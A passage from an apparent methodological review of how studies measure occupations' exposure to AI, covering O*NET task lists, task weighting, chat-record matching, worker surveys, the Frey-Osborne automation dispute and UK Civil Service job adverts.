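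However, JAAT cannot fill most of the gaps that TaskNet found. It matches text to existing O\*NET statements, so a task with no O\*NET counterpart either goes unmatched or is matched to the nearest one. For a barista advert, one of the paper's examples, TaskMatch correctly returns serving drinks, restocking shelves and taking part in training. It also returns assigning duties to project personnel and determining packaging requirements, which are doubtful for a barista. None of its five matches covers cleaning the espresso machine or taking payments, both of which the advert mentions.

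A later use of the same tool shows how much checking its matches can need. JAAT's *Extensions of occupational relatedness* reports that TaskMatch linked 111,109 workplace accident reports to 6,187 different O\*NET tasks. The team removed emergency-response tasks and had a language model review the remaining 6,060, of which it kept 610. The review also required evidence that the task had played a part in the accident, so 10% is not the tool's accuracy rate. But counting every matched task would have overstated the number of relevant tasks about tenfold.

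Job adverts also have gaps, whatever the matching tool. Employers write them to attract applicants, and may leave out unpleasant duties and routine ones that every applicant would expect. Jobs with high turnover also produce more adverts than jobs that people rarely leave. These gaps can bias exposure estimates in either direction. An advert for a clerk that mentions the accounting software but not sorting the post will make the job look more exposed than it is, while one that focuses on teamwork and reliability may make it look less exposed.

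### Signs that a list is too old or too thin

Much of the evidence is in O\*NET's own files, and a researcher can check it before scoring a single task.

- **The dates come before the change under study.** For a question about the effects of chatbots, ratings from 2021 describe the job before the chatbots. That may be acceptable as a baseline, but it is not a description of current work.
- **Few workers answered, or the ratings are missing.** The ratings file gives confidence intervals and flags estimates with low precision. Twelve of the 923 occupations with task statements have no task ratings at all.
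- **The occupation has emerging tasks.** O\*NET's own analysts have then found work that the main list lacks, and the estimate should at least be run with those tasks included.
- **Fresh descriptions of the job do not fit the list.** A researcher can take a few dozen task reports from interviews, or activities from recent adverts, and count how many match a statement. The share that matches gives a value for *c* in the range above. If the range includes the threshold, the list is too thin to say which side of it the occupation is on, even if it is good enough for a rough average.
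- **The question is narrower than the occupation.** Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, found O\*NET's tasks too coarse to follow the automation of AI research, even in the occupations closest to "AI researcher". In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), it proposed a separate task list for that work. Jobs that have no code of their own are the extreme case, because they have no list to check.

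## Setting the size and weight of each task

Two complete task lists for the same job can produce different exposure scores if they divide the work differently. Suppose an occupation has four tasks that each take a quarter of the working day, and AI could greatly speed up only one, handling correspondence. With equal weights, the occupation scores 25%. If an analyst splits correspondence into drafting letters, proofreading them and summarizing the replies, three of the six listed tasks are exposed and the equally weighted score rises to 50%, although the work hasn't changed.

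Weighting tasks by time removes the error. The three new statements share the quarter of the day that the original took, so each has a weight of one-twelfth, and the score returns to 25% (3 × 1/12).

The same error can affect the bookkeeping clerks' list. Their β score of 0.44 came from 18 points out of a total weight of 41. Suppose O\*NET's analysts split the core task of coding documents, which earns a full point, into four core tasks. The clerks would then have 24 points out of a total weight of 47, for a score of 0.51. In the small economy of clerks and dishwashers, that edit would raise the number of workers above the half-exposed line from zero to a million.

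### Large tasks hide their parts

Splitting a task can also change its label, which time weights cannot correct. Under the 2023 rubric, a task is exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes. Suppose a task takes an hour, including 20 minutes of writing that AI could do almost instantly. AI would save only a third of the time, so the rater labels the whole hour unexposed. If the writing were listed as a separate task, a third of the hour would be exposed. If the writing took 40 minutes, leaving the task undivided would overstate exposure, because the whole hour would count as exposed instead of two-thirds of it.

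In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi instruct each model to split a task into two to five subtasks and label the whole task by the part that takes the most time. A task therefore doesn't count as exposed just because AI can speed up a small part of it. But this rule can miss tasks for which people already use AI. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, one version of the index rates 304, or 24%, as unexposed. Most of these involve some drafting or documentation, though other work takes up more of the time. People evidently use AI for pieces of work smaller than the tasks O\*NET lists.

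### Choosing the weights

Exposure studies mostly choose among four kinds of weight.

| Weight | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No data needed | Splitting or merging statements changes the score |
| Core against supplemental, usually 2 to 1 | O\*NET's cut-offs for relevance and importance | All core tasks count the same, however long they take |
| Importance | Ratings by workers in O\*NET's survey | A task can be vital and take five minutes a month |
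| Time share | Estimates based on how often workers do a task, or a language model's guess | O\*NET does not record how long a task takes |

For the clerks, equal weights give 13 ÷ 28, or 0.46, against 0.44 with the 2-to-1 rule. Dropping the supplemental tasks altogether gives 0.38.

A short formula shows when the choice matters:

weighted score − equal-weight score = *r* × *v* × *d*

Here *r* is the correlation between the weights and the exposure scores of an occupation's tasks, *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and *d* is the standard deviation of the scores. In the six-statement example, the exposed statements are exactly those with the small time weights, so *r* is −1. Both *v* and *d* are 0.5, so the product of *r*, *v* and *d* is −0.25, which lowers the score from 50% back to 25%.

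Importance ratings have a small *v*. The clerks' core tasks have ratings from 78 to 94, and if they are spread evenly over that range, *v* is about 0.05. With a *d* of 0.3, which is roughly what the 2023 scores imply within occupations, importance weights could change the score for those tasks by less than 0.02. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz found a similarly small effect when they recalculated an older index of suitability for machine learning. Its occupation scores with equal weights and with importance weights had a correlation of 0.986.

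Time shares vary far more, so they can have a larger effect on a score. With a *v* of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.3, the clerks' equal-weight score would rise from 0.46 to about 0.52.

Even so, Steele and Cruz report that Massenkoff and McCrory's estimates for Claude were insensitive to time weights. That can happen if exposed tasks take as much time on average as other tasks. The estimate for a single occupation could still change a lot, and a small change is enough to move an occupation across a nearby threshold. Steele and Cruz also describe the 2023 scores of Eloundou and her co-authors as insensitive to weighting, but Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, cite the same study to support the point that weights can matter.

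### Turning frequency into time

Bouquet and Sheffi estimate time shares from O\*NET's own survey. It asks workers whether they do a task and, if so, how often, on a seven-point scale that runs up to "hourly or more". The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what share of all workers in the occupation gave each answer, counting those who do not do the task as "never".
2. Convert the answers into occurrences per year (0 for never, then 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080) and take the average.
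3. Divide each task's average by the total for the occupation, so that the shares add up to one.

Suppose 80% of clerks match invoices, half of them daily (260 times a year) and half several times a day (780). Those who match invoices average 520 times a year, so the average across all clerks is 0.8 × 520, or 416. If 50% of clerks run payroll about twice a month (24 times a year), the average across all clerks is 12. Matching invoices then makes up 97% of the two tasks' combined total.

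That percentage is a share of time only if both tasks take equally long, which Bouquet and Sheffi assume for all tasks within an occupation. If a payroll run takes eight hours and a batch of invoices takes ten minutes, payroll takes 96 hours a year and invoices take 69, so payroll's share of the time is 58%, not 3%.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. If non-routine tasks take twice as long, the original shares still explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted ones. If they take five times as long, the figure falls to 56%. Bouquet and Sheffi conclude that frequency dominates, partly because durations are unlikely to differ by more than 10 to 1, but the payroll run and the batch of invoices differ by 48 to 1. The test also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor, so it is a weak check for rare tasks that take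 a long time. Nobody has yet checked the shares against measured hours, which Bouquet and Sheffi call the first priority.

Still, the shares are probably closer to working time than equal weights are. The top three tasks take up 31% of an occupation's work on average, while equal weights would give any three tasks 16% in the median occupation, which has 19 tasks. The estimates cover only 661 occupations, so the others need another method.

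Bouquet and Sheffi also combined their shares with the 2023 exposure labels. They found that 15% of labor input is directly exposed and 42% is exposed through added software. These categories account for 15% and 51% of pay. If software-dependent tasks count for half, average exposure is 36% of labor input but 41% of the wage bill. Researchers should therefore state whether an estimate measures labor input or pay.

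### Scoring broader activities

O\*NET groups its task statements into three broader levels. Researchers use these levels when they want fewer items to score or when their data are too vague to match to individual tasks.

| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | About 18,800 | Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information |
| Detailed work activity | About 2,100 | Prepare research reports |
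| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Edit written materials or documents |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Documenting/Recording Information |

Most task statements belong to one occupation, while many occupations share the broader activities. Suppose workers in one occupation record invoices, a task that is 90% exposed, and workers in another record what a patient looks like on arrival, which is 10% exposed. If a researcher scores the shared activity "recording information" at 50%, both occupations get 50%. The average across the two is right if they spend equal time on the activity, but the scores no longer show the difference between them. At the broadest level, every occupation's estimate combines the same 41 activity scores, so estimates differ only because each activity's importance varies by occupation.

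According to Steele and Cruz, Massenkoff and McCrory found that their occupation scores were somewhat sensitive to the level of the classification, and Steele and Cruz found the same in their own trials with Claude data. Their published comparison, in which task-based scores spread about five times as widely as activity-based ones, is harder to interpret. They assumed that AI could do 50 to 80% of the tasks people most often bring to Claude, and 5% of tasks with no recorded use. For the broad activities in the ChatGPT data, they assumed values from 5% to 30%. A weighted average of those values cannot exceed 30%, yet the published scores based on ChatGPT run from 27% to 40%. The calculation must have included some other step, so the exact spread may not be reliable.

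Data sources agree more closely when activities are grouped more broadly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a worker survey with ChatGPT records on how AI use divides among activities. The correlation was 0.11 across 332 intermediate activities and 0.54 across 37 broader ones. The survey's correlation with Claude records rose from 0.34 to 0.54, but its correlation with Microsoft Copilot records rose only from 0.10 to 0.21. A researcher who needs reliable national totals may prefer the broader level, but it loses much of the detail needed to tell similar occupations apart.

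### Splitting activities into steps

Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, divided detailed work activities into "micro-actions". Four language models each drafted a sequence of steps for an activity, read one another's drafts and voted on the best version. Three stronger models settled most of the contested cases. This produced 15,817 steps for 1,961 activities, about eight each.

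Software then grouped the steps by similar wording. On Gao and Huang's own 0-to-1 exposure index, physical work with tools had the lowest average, 0.05, and planning and design had the highest, 0.50. The averages of the other six groups they compared differed by at most 0.11. None of 20,000 random regroupings produced a gap as large as the one between the highest and lowest groups, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Gao and Huang argue that occupation scores hide these differences by averaging across them.

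However, dividing activities into steps did not produce finer exposure scores. Gao and Huang took their scores from the activity level or, for some comparison indices, from whole occupations, so every step of an activity has the same score. The study shows that activities made of different kinds of steps have different scores, but it cannot show that some steps of an activity are more exposed than others.

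Nobody observed workers performing the steps, either. Three human annotators checked the type of ability needed for 150 of the steps, but they did not check whether the sequence was right. The prompt asked for five to twelve steps per activity, so the number of steps depends on the prompt as well as the work.

The study's best-known figure is that about a third of steps are generic ones, such as reviewing or documenting, which occur in every occupation. Gao and Huang acknowledge that this is a share of steps, not of time. In their opening example, a plumber repairs a burst pipe in eleven steps, from receiving the request to filing the record. If AI could handle four steps that together take 10 minutes of a two-hour visit, those would be 36% of the steps but 8% of the time.

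When Gao and Huang divided their diagnostic group into three, average exposure ranged from 0.03 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.60 for analyzing data. The steps in the original group had similar wording, such as "inspect" and "review", but described very different work. Dividing categories more finely helps most when it separates work that AI handles differently, and similar wording is an unreliable guide to whether AI handles two steps alike.

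### Matching chat records to tasks

Observed-use measures start from conversations rather than task lists, and a language model assigns each conversation to a task. Companies define the unit differently. OpenAI classifies individual ChatGPT messages, using the ten preceding messages as context, and assigns them to intermediate activities. Anthropic assigns entire Claude conversations to O\*NET task statements. In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers matched 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations to activities, and a conversation that matched several counted as a fraction of each. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace Copilot, classifies what the user wanted separately from what the AI did, then aggregates the results into generalized activities.

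The number of chats about a task is not the number of workers who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write it as a product:

chats about a task = workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose 40% of workers do task X, and 10% of them use AI for it, with one chat each. Another 5% do task Y, and 60% of them use AI for it, with four chats each. Per 100 workers, 4 people produce 4 chats for X, and 3 people produce 12 chats for Y. Counting chats makes Y look three times as important, although more workers use AI for X.

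To score occupations, the analyst must also decide how to treat a task or activity that several occupations share. Suppose the records contain 1,000 chats about a task listed for both occupation A, which has 900,000 workers, and occupation B, which has 100,000.

| Rule | Occupation A | Occupation B | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each | 1,000 | 1,000 | The total becomes 2,000 |
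| Equal division | 500 | 500 | B's workers appear nine times as active as A's |
| Division by employment | 900 | 100 | Both appear equally active, by assumption |

None of these rules uses information about who wrote the chats. Steele and Cruz divided queries equally when a task belonged to several generalized activities. They also reported that the average occupation accounted for 0.14% of Claude queries. Across 872 occupations, that adds up to about 122%, which suggests that they gave full credit to each occupation that lists a task. Exact duplicates are rare among task statements, at about 2% of unique tasks in the data that Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi matched. Intermediate activities are usually shared, so the choice of rule matters much more for them.

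### Minimum-use cut-offs

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, which Anthropic published in March 2026, avoids some of these problems by asking only whether a task has enough recorded use. A task that clears the minimum of about 100 uses and has a 2023 β score of at least 0.5 gets:

coverage = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of use that is automated

In automated use, Claude does the work largely by itself. If 60% of a task's use is automated, its coverage is 80%. Massenkoff and McCrory then average coverage across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of the time it takes. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and 30% of workers are in occupations with no coverage.

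With a cut-off, splitting a task has the opposite effect to the one in the opening example. Suppose a task has 150 recorded uses. If O\*NET's analysts had written it as two statements, each might have 75, so both would fall below the cut-off and score zero. A more detailed task list can therefore lower measured exposure without any change in how people use AI.

The cut-off is also harder to reach in small occupations. If each user contributes one chat to the sample, a task reaches 100 chats in a specialty of 1,000 workers only if one in ten uses Claude for it, compared with one in 10,000 in an occupation of a million. In the data that Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi matched, only 7.6% of tasks had positive coverage. A zero can mean that AI doesn't help with the task, that few people do it, or that those who do it use a different product. Anthropic sets the minimum partly to protect privacy, so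 lowering it may not be an option. Calculating exposure with the zeros treated first as unexposed and then as unknown would at least show how much the estimate depends on them.

### Asking workers what they use AI for

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers instead of matching chats to occupations. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, which is conducted online among US adults aged 18 to 64 and designed to resemble the Current Population Survey. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, it reached 13,920 employed people whose occupations could be coded.

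Each worker typed in a job title, and software suggested matching occupations. The survey then showed the worker the ten detailed activities with the highest importance scores for that occupation. Workers ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and workers who used generative AI at work ticked the ones it regularly helped with. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the official survey's mix of workers, including their occupations.

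"Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. An analyst who assigned those chats to the occupations that list editing would give these workers a share of ChatGPT use more than six times their share of the workforce. In the survey, editing makes up 0.1% of AI use. Use is similarly concentrated in the Claude records, where designing computer systems makes up 16.7%, and in the Copilot records, where gathering information makes up 23.2%. The ten largest activities account for 46 to 61% of use in the three sets of chat records, and 22% in the survey.

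Bick and colleagues attribute much of this to classifiers not knowing the user's occupation. O\*NET's activities often combine an action with its purpose. When an economics professor asks AI to analyze data, O\*NET would describe her activity as researching a topic in her field. A classifier that sees only the chat may choose "Analyze data to identify trends", which O\*NET does not list for economics professors. Classifiers therefore group chats from many occupations under a few generic activities, and analysts then attribute those chats to the wrong workers.

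The survey is also biased, because a lawyer who edits contracts cannot report editing unless it is among the ten activities she is shown. Its 0.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how much people use AI for editing, and ChatGPT's 15.1% may describe the action correctly. The mismatch is strong evidence against using chats to assign AI use to occupations, but much weaker evidence that the classifiers misread the chats. Platform users also differ from the workforce. Massenkoff and McCrory's cut-off limits the distortion from generic tasks, since a task with 10,000 chats counts no more than one with 100. It does not help specialized tasks that fall below the cut-off because their chats were classified under a generic heading.

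### Uneven use within occupations

Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only 40% have rates above 50%. Fewer than 3% of activities have rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. Most occupation codes include both users and non-users.

Occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI, while ζ, the highest of the three 2023 exposure scores, explains 8.1%. Use also varies widely among workers doing the same detailed activity. The activity explains 11% of the variation in use, and adding an indicator for each person raises this to 44%, so some people use AI across most of their work while others doing the same work use it for very little. Age, sex, race and education account for little of this difference between people. Experience with AI may explain part of it, because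 people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to about 0.4 more activities than newer users with similar jobs.

Two clerks with identical tasks may differ only in whether they have tried AI or have permission to use it, so uneven use does not prove uneven exposure. Exposure scores did better at ranking occupations, where β explained 40% of the variation in adoption and ζ explained 50%. Predicted and actual adoption differed most where rules or habits may restrict AI. Based on ζ, 54% of receptionists would be expected to use AI, but 7.6% do.

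Estimates for small occupations are imprecise. Bick and colleagues include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a 60% adoption rate among 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. That may explain some surprising results, such as the 61% rate for construction equipment operators. Workers may also fail to notice AI built into other software, so the survey probably understates use.

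### Credit for tools that do not exist yet

An analyst must also decide how much to count a task that AI could speed up only with software that nobody has built. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi tested that choice across the whole O\*NET list. They had seven openly available language models label 18,796 tasks under a 2026 rubric. Each model did so twice, once from the task and occupation alone and once with news and research about current AI, facts about working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into parts. The researchers then combined the seven ratings, either with equal weights or with weights chosen to match Massenkoff and McCrory's coverage scores, and used Bouquet and Sheffi's time shares to turn task scores into occupation scores.

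Without the context, the equally weighted version put 69.0 million US workers in occupations that were more than half exposed, counting tasks that need more software as half exposed. Adding the context lowered the figure to 39.0 million, and matching to Claude use lowered it further to 30.1 million.

Changing the credit moved the totals further. The table sets the new index, with the context included, beside the 2023 scores.

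| Credit | 2023 scores (millions of workers) | New index, equal weights | New index, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 scores are the most sensitive to the credit because they put 41% of tasks in the classes that need added software or image capabilities. With the context, the new models put only 12 to 24% of tasks there. The matched index therefore counts more exposed workers than the 2023 scores at low credit and fewer at high credit. Which index finds more exposure depends on the credit used, and readers may not be told what it was.

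The credit also changes which occupations count as exposed. The rank correlation between the matched index and the 2023 scores is 0.54 with no credit and 0.92 with half credit or more. For the bookkeeping clerks, the illustrative score is (4 + 28 × credit) ÷ 41, which passes one half when the credit reaches 0.59.

Mouchel and his co-authors argue that no data can settle the right value for the credit. The matched index's correlation with observed Claude use varies only between 0.65 and 0.70 across the five credits, so records of AI use do not identify one either. But the period being studied can guide the choice. For a description of work this year, the credit could reflect how many employers have already connected AI to their internal systems. A government planning retraining for the next five years has reason to set the credit higher and to publish the count at several values.

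## Checking whether one score can stand for everyone in an occupation

Even with a complete, well-weighted task list, everyone who shares an occupation code gets the same score. The best-known dispute about this practice began in 2013, when the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2016, three economists in Germany reused their scores but allowed for differences between people in the same occupation, and estimated 9%.

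### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked whether machine learning and mobile robots could take over whole occupations, which is a narrower question than AI exposure. O\*NET's 2010 release described 903 occupations, but official headcounts used broader codes, so they averaged the O\*NET ratings within each of those codes, which left 702 occupations. They excluded the "All Other" codes, which covered 4.6 million jobs, or 3% of employment, because O\*NET has no data for them.

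Frey and Osborne read the task lists of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

To cover the rest, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings for things that machines did badly at the time, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on which combinations of ratings went with a 1, then used it to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of being a 1. They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half, a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They called any probability above 0.7 high risk, which put 47% of workers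 in high-risk occupations. Another 19% were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were in occupations below 0.3.

The 98% probability for bookkeeping clerks means that their nine ratings closely resemble those of the occupations labelled 1, not that a computer could do 98% of their work. Because the labels were all-or-nothing and covered only clear cases, most occupations, and therefore all the workers in them, got probabilities near 0 or 1.

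### Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same occupation often do quite different things. They used PIAAC, the survey of adult skills run by the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), in which workers report the tasks of their own jobs. The survey gave only broad two-digit ISCO codes, so one respondent could match many of the 702 occupations. They dealt with this as follows:

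1. Copy each US respondent once for every 2013 score that might apply, and give the copies equal weights that add up to one.
2. Estimate how the scores vary with the respondents' tasks and with their sex, education, skills, income, industry and size of firm.
3. Use that relationship to predict a score for each respondent.
4. Give more weight to the copies whose 2013 score is close to the prediction, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.
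5. Count the respondents whose predicted score is at least 70%.

The estimated share of jobs at high risk of automation was 9% in the United States and 9% on average across 21 OECD countries. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) later found that, with other things held equal, accounting for the different tasks within occupations cut the US share from 38% to 9%.

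The workers' answers moved most scores away from 0 and 1 for two reasons. One is that jobs within an occupation differ. The 2013 score for bookkeeping clerks was 98%, but only 24% of them work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the score was 92% and the share only 4%. Policy Network, a think tank, says workers seem to specialise in different "non-automatable niches" within their profession. A model that takes such work into account will give most clerks a score below 98%.

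The other reason is that predictions from a regression vary less than the scores used to fit it, unless the fit is perfect. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations that score 0.95 and half in occupations that score 0.05, and everyone in an occupation does identical work. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.45. If the survey answers explain a quarter of the variance, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.225. Assuming the predictions are roughly normally distributed around 0.5, about 19% of workers are above 0.7, down from 50%, even though work doesn't vary within occupations.

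### Frey and Osborne's reply, and the OECD's 14%

In 2018 Nedelkoska and Quintini made another estimate for the OECD, again using the PIAAC survey. It covered 32 countries, according to the Pathways Commission's *Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019). They estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation and another 32% had a risk of between 50% and 70%.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, answered both studies. They conceded that their own method could not capture differences within occupations, and that data on individuals had merits. But they thought such differences probably played a minor role, because a taxi driver's or a cashier's job is much the same everywhere. They had several further objections:

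- Arntz and her co-authors had included sex, education and income among the predictors. A female taxi driver with a PhD would therefore look safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades.
- The OECD team left out such demographic variables, which might explain why its figure was higher, but it had not published the spread of scores within each occupation. Without that, nobody could check that the spread accounted for the gap between 14% and 47%.
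- Employers can simplify jobs to suit a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different tasks depending on soil and weather, and nearly all of them ended up with a tractor.
- The 2013 classifier reproduced the expert labels more accurately than the OECD's linear model did.

The objection about predictors is strong, though income is partly a stand-in for seniority, and senior accountants do different work from junior ones. The tractor argument is good for what could happen over decades. It is less convincing for estimating how much of today's work AI could do, because that depends partly on how jobs differ today. The point about accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because the expert labels describe whole occupations. A model could reproduce all 70 of them without showing how two clerks' work differs.

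The request for data was still unmet two years later, when Frey told the New Statesman (2020) that the OECD had not shown "a single plot or figure" on the variation its argument relied on.

### How much of the gap comes from resolution

The 47% and 9% estimates are 38 percentage points apart. Replacing occupation scores with individual ones accounts for 29 of those points (38% to 9%), or about three-quarters. The remaining nine (47% to 38%) must come from other differences, such as the survey's sample and its broader codes.

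That is better read as an upper limit on the effect of resolution than as a measurement of it, because individual scores in the 2016 method depend on the regression as well as the tasks, and the regression includes sex, income and education. The OECD's higher figure suggests that these demographic variables may change the estimate by a few percentage points, although the two studies also differ in their countries and models. However, Arntz and colleagues, who found 12% of German jobs at risk, point out that Dengler and Matthes found 15% with a different method. The low figures are therefore unlikely to be purely a product of one regression.

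The gap between the two estimates also depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, the OECD's 14% is 33 points below the 47% from the 2013 scores. At 0.5, the OECD's share rises to 46% (14% plus 32%), and its median job had a risk of 48%. The share above 0.5 on the 2013 scores must be between 47% (the high-risk group) and 66% (the high-risk and medium-risk groups together), so the gap is between 1 and 20 points, even though the estimates cover different sets of countries. Using individual data changes estimates of the share of highly exposed jobs more than it changes estimates for the typical job.

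### What 2.7 million advertised tasks show

Neither side had detailed records of what people with the same job label were doing. Something close to that now exists for one large employer, the UK Civil Service. A study by Ledingham and colleagues, revised in August 2026, uses 283,484 job adverts from 2018 to 2026, covering 748,690 posts in 83 departments.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed 2.7 million tasks from the adverts, roughly ten per advert, and scored them. Seven other models then scored the same tasks. Each score is the share of a task's content that current AI systems could perform, in steps of 0.1, and the study averages the eight models' scores. The 2023 rubric is instead based on whether AI would halve the time a task takes.

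Adverts don't give the hours spent on each task, so the researchers assumed that employers mention the biggest duties first. Each task gets three-quarters of the weight of the one before it. In an advert with eight tasks, the first gets 28% of the weight and the last gets 4%. The researchers based the three-quarters figure on conversations with hiring managers and have not formally tested it, but flatter and steeper weights gave similar overall results. They also reweighted the adverts so that the mix of departments, grades and professions matched the actual workforce.

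The average post scored 0.363. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variance in task scores. The other 34.7% was between roles, and only this part can make a shared score wrong. The Civil Service's categories of profession and grade, the nearest thing in the data to an occupation code, explain 4.0% of the total variance, or about a ninth of the variance between roles. Adding the department raises the figure to 13.4% of the total, which leaves 61% of the variance between roles unexplained.

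The differences between roles are moderate, even though these percentages make occupation scores look nearly useless. The standard deviation between roles is 0.088 (a variance of 0.0077), and it is about 0.083 among roles that share a profession and grade. A single score for everyone in that category would therefore typically be about 0.08 too high or too low for a particular role. An error of that size matters mainly when a score is near a cutoff.

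The categories are also broad. There are 31 professions plus an "Other" group, and one profession, Operational Delivery, accounts for 53% of the posts. Ordinary occupation codes would divide these jobs more finely and probably explain more than 4.0%.

The study compares the adverts for three professions with the standard task lists, which it scored in the same way. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

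| | Economists | HR managers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score from adverts | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.36 (0.11) |
| Mean score from O\*NET's list | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.32 (0.13) | 0.42 (0.18) |
| Mean score from ISCO-08's list | 0.61 (0.07) | 0.40 (0.11) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Number of adverts | 2,818 | 3,600 | 3,770 |
| Tasks on O\*NET's list | 13 | 23 | 15 |
| Tasks on ISCO-08's list | 12 | 11 | 10 |

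Economists score above 0.5 on both standard lists but average 0.39 on the adverts, so an analyst using either list would count every government economist as more than half exposed. ISCO-08's twelve tasks for economists also cover econometricians and economic advisers, which may partly explain the gap. The differences for HR managers and lawyers are smaller and do not all go in the same direction.

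The standard deviations for the adverts are averages over individually scored roles, so they seem to measure how much the tasks within one role differ, rather than how much one economist's job differs from another's. The 0.083 from the variance split is a better measure of differences between jobs. With a spread of 0.083 instead of 0.10, the rough calculation for the 19% headline adds 1.7 points, not 2.4.

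### How far one employer's adverts generalise

Some of the measured difference between posts is probably noise, because two managers can describe the same job differently and models can score the same line differently. When the researchers rescored 10,000 adverts with older versions of two of the models, the role-level scores correlated at only 0.54 and 0.36 with those from the newer versions. Averaging eight models removes much of this variation between models. The averaged scores also agreed well with those of fifteen expert reviewers, who scored 71 tasks from ten roles. The correlation between the reviewers' mean scores and the models' was 0.91 at role level.

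The models' scores differed most for administrative and clerical tasks. About half the models gave scores near zero and the other half gave high scores, depending on whether they classified the task as needing a person to be physically involved. A single score is therefore least certain for the kind of work bookkeeping clerks do.

Other features of the data hide differences. Only 4% of the adverts were for ten or more posts, but they account for almost half of all the posts. Every post in a national campaign for prison officers, for instance, gets the same score, although the work may differ between prisons. In the researchers' experience, Civil Service adverts tend to omit routine administration, which is likely to be more exposed than the rest of the job, so the average score of 0.363 may be too low.

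The Civil Service employs border guards, job-centre staff and lawyers as well as policy officials, so it is more varied than most employers. But it has one recruitment platform and one set of grades. Private firms share neither, so jobs with the same title could differ more between them. The split of 65.3% and 4.0% is specific to this workforce and scoring method, and it should not be applied to a national economy. The finding that jobs with the same label differ enough to matter near a cutoff does apply more widely, because surveys of workers and employers, with different weaknesses, also find differences.

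### What British workers report about their own jobs

The UK index that gave such different counts with nine language models is based on workers' reports about their own jobs (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*). In the Skills and Employment Surveys, British workers rate how important each of up to 44 activities is in their job, from 1 (essential) to 0 (not at all important). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the exposure of each of the 1,100 combinations of activity and broad occupational group five times. It gave a probability for each exposure class rather than picking one, because an activity as general as problem-solving includes both exposed and unexposed work.

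A worker's score is then:

score = sum of (importance × exposure of the activity) ÷ sum of importance

Exposure that depends on software counts for half. Suppose two workers in the same occupational group do only two tasks, writing, which the model rates at 0.8, and dealing with customers, which it rates at 0.2. If writing is essential to the first worker's job (a weight of 1) and dealing with customers is fairly unimportant (0.25), that worker scores (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or 0.68. The second worker, for whom the importance is reversed, scores 0.32.

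In practice, workers differed much less. The mean score was 0.40, and the middle 80% of workers scored between 0.23 and 0.51. Only 13% scored above 0.5. Occupation accounted for most of the differences. Older occupation-level measures together explained about 82% of the variance in workers' scores, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.05 within occupations.

Occupation averages also predicted AI use well. A worker one standard deviation higher on the index was 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to report using AI at work. When the researchers replaced each worker's own score with the average for the other workers in the same three-digit occupation, the difference was still 10 percentage points. Using one score per occupation therefore loses little when predicting which occupations will take up AI. Between 2017 and 2023–24 the average score rose by 1.8 points, and almost none of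 the rise came from changes within occupations.

Occupation explains 82% of the variance in scores in a British survey but only about a ninth of the variance between roles in a study of Civil Service job adverts, partly because the samples differ. The survey covers the whole economy, with scores from 0.12 for packers to 0.52 for IT professionals. The average scores of Civil Service professions run only from 0.31 to 0.48, so differences within professions make up a larger share of the variance. The spread within categories is fairly close in the two studies, at about 0.05 in the survey and 0.08 in the adverts. The percentage of variance that occupation explains should therefore be read alongside the size of the total variance.

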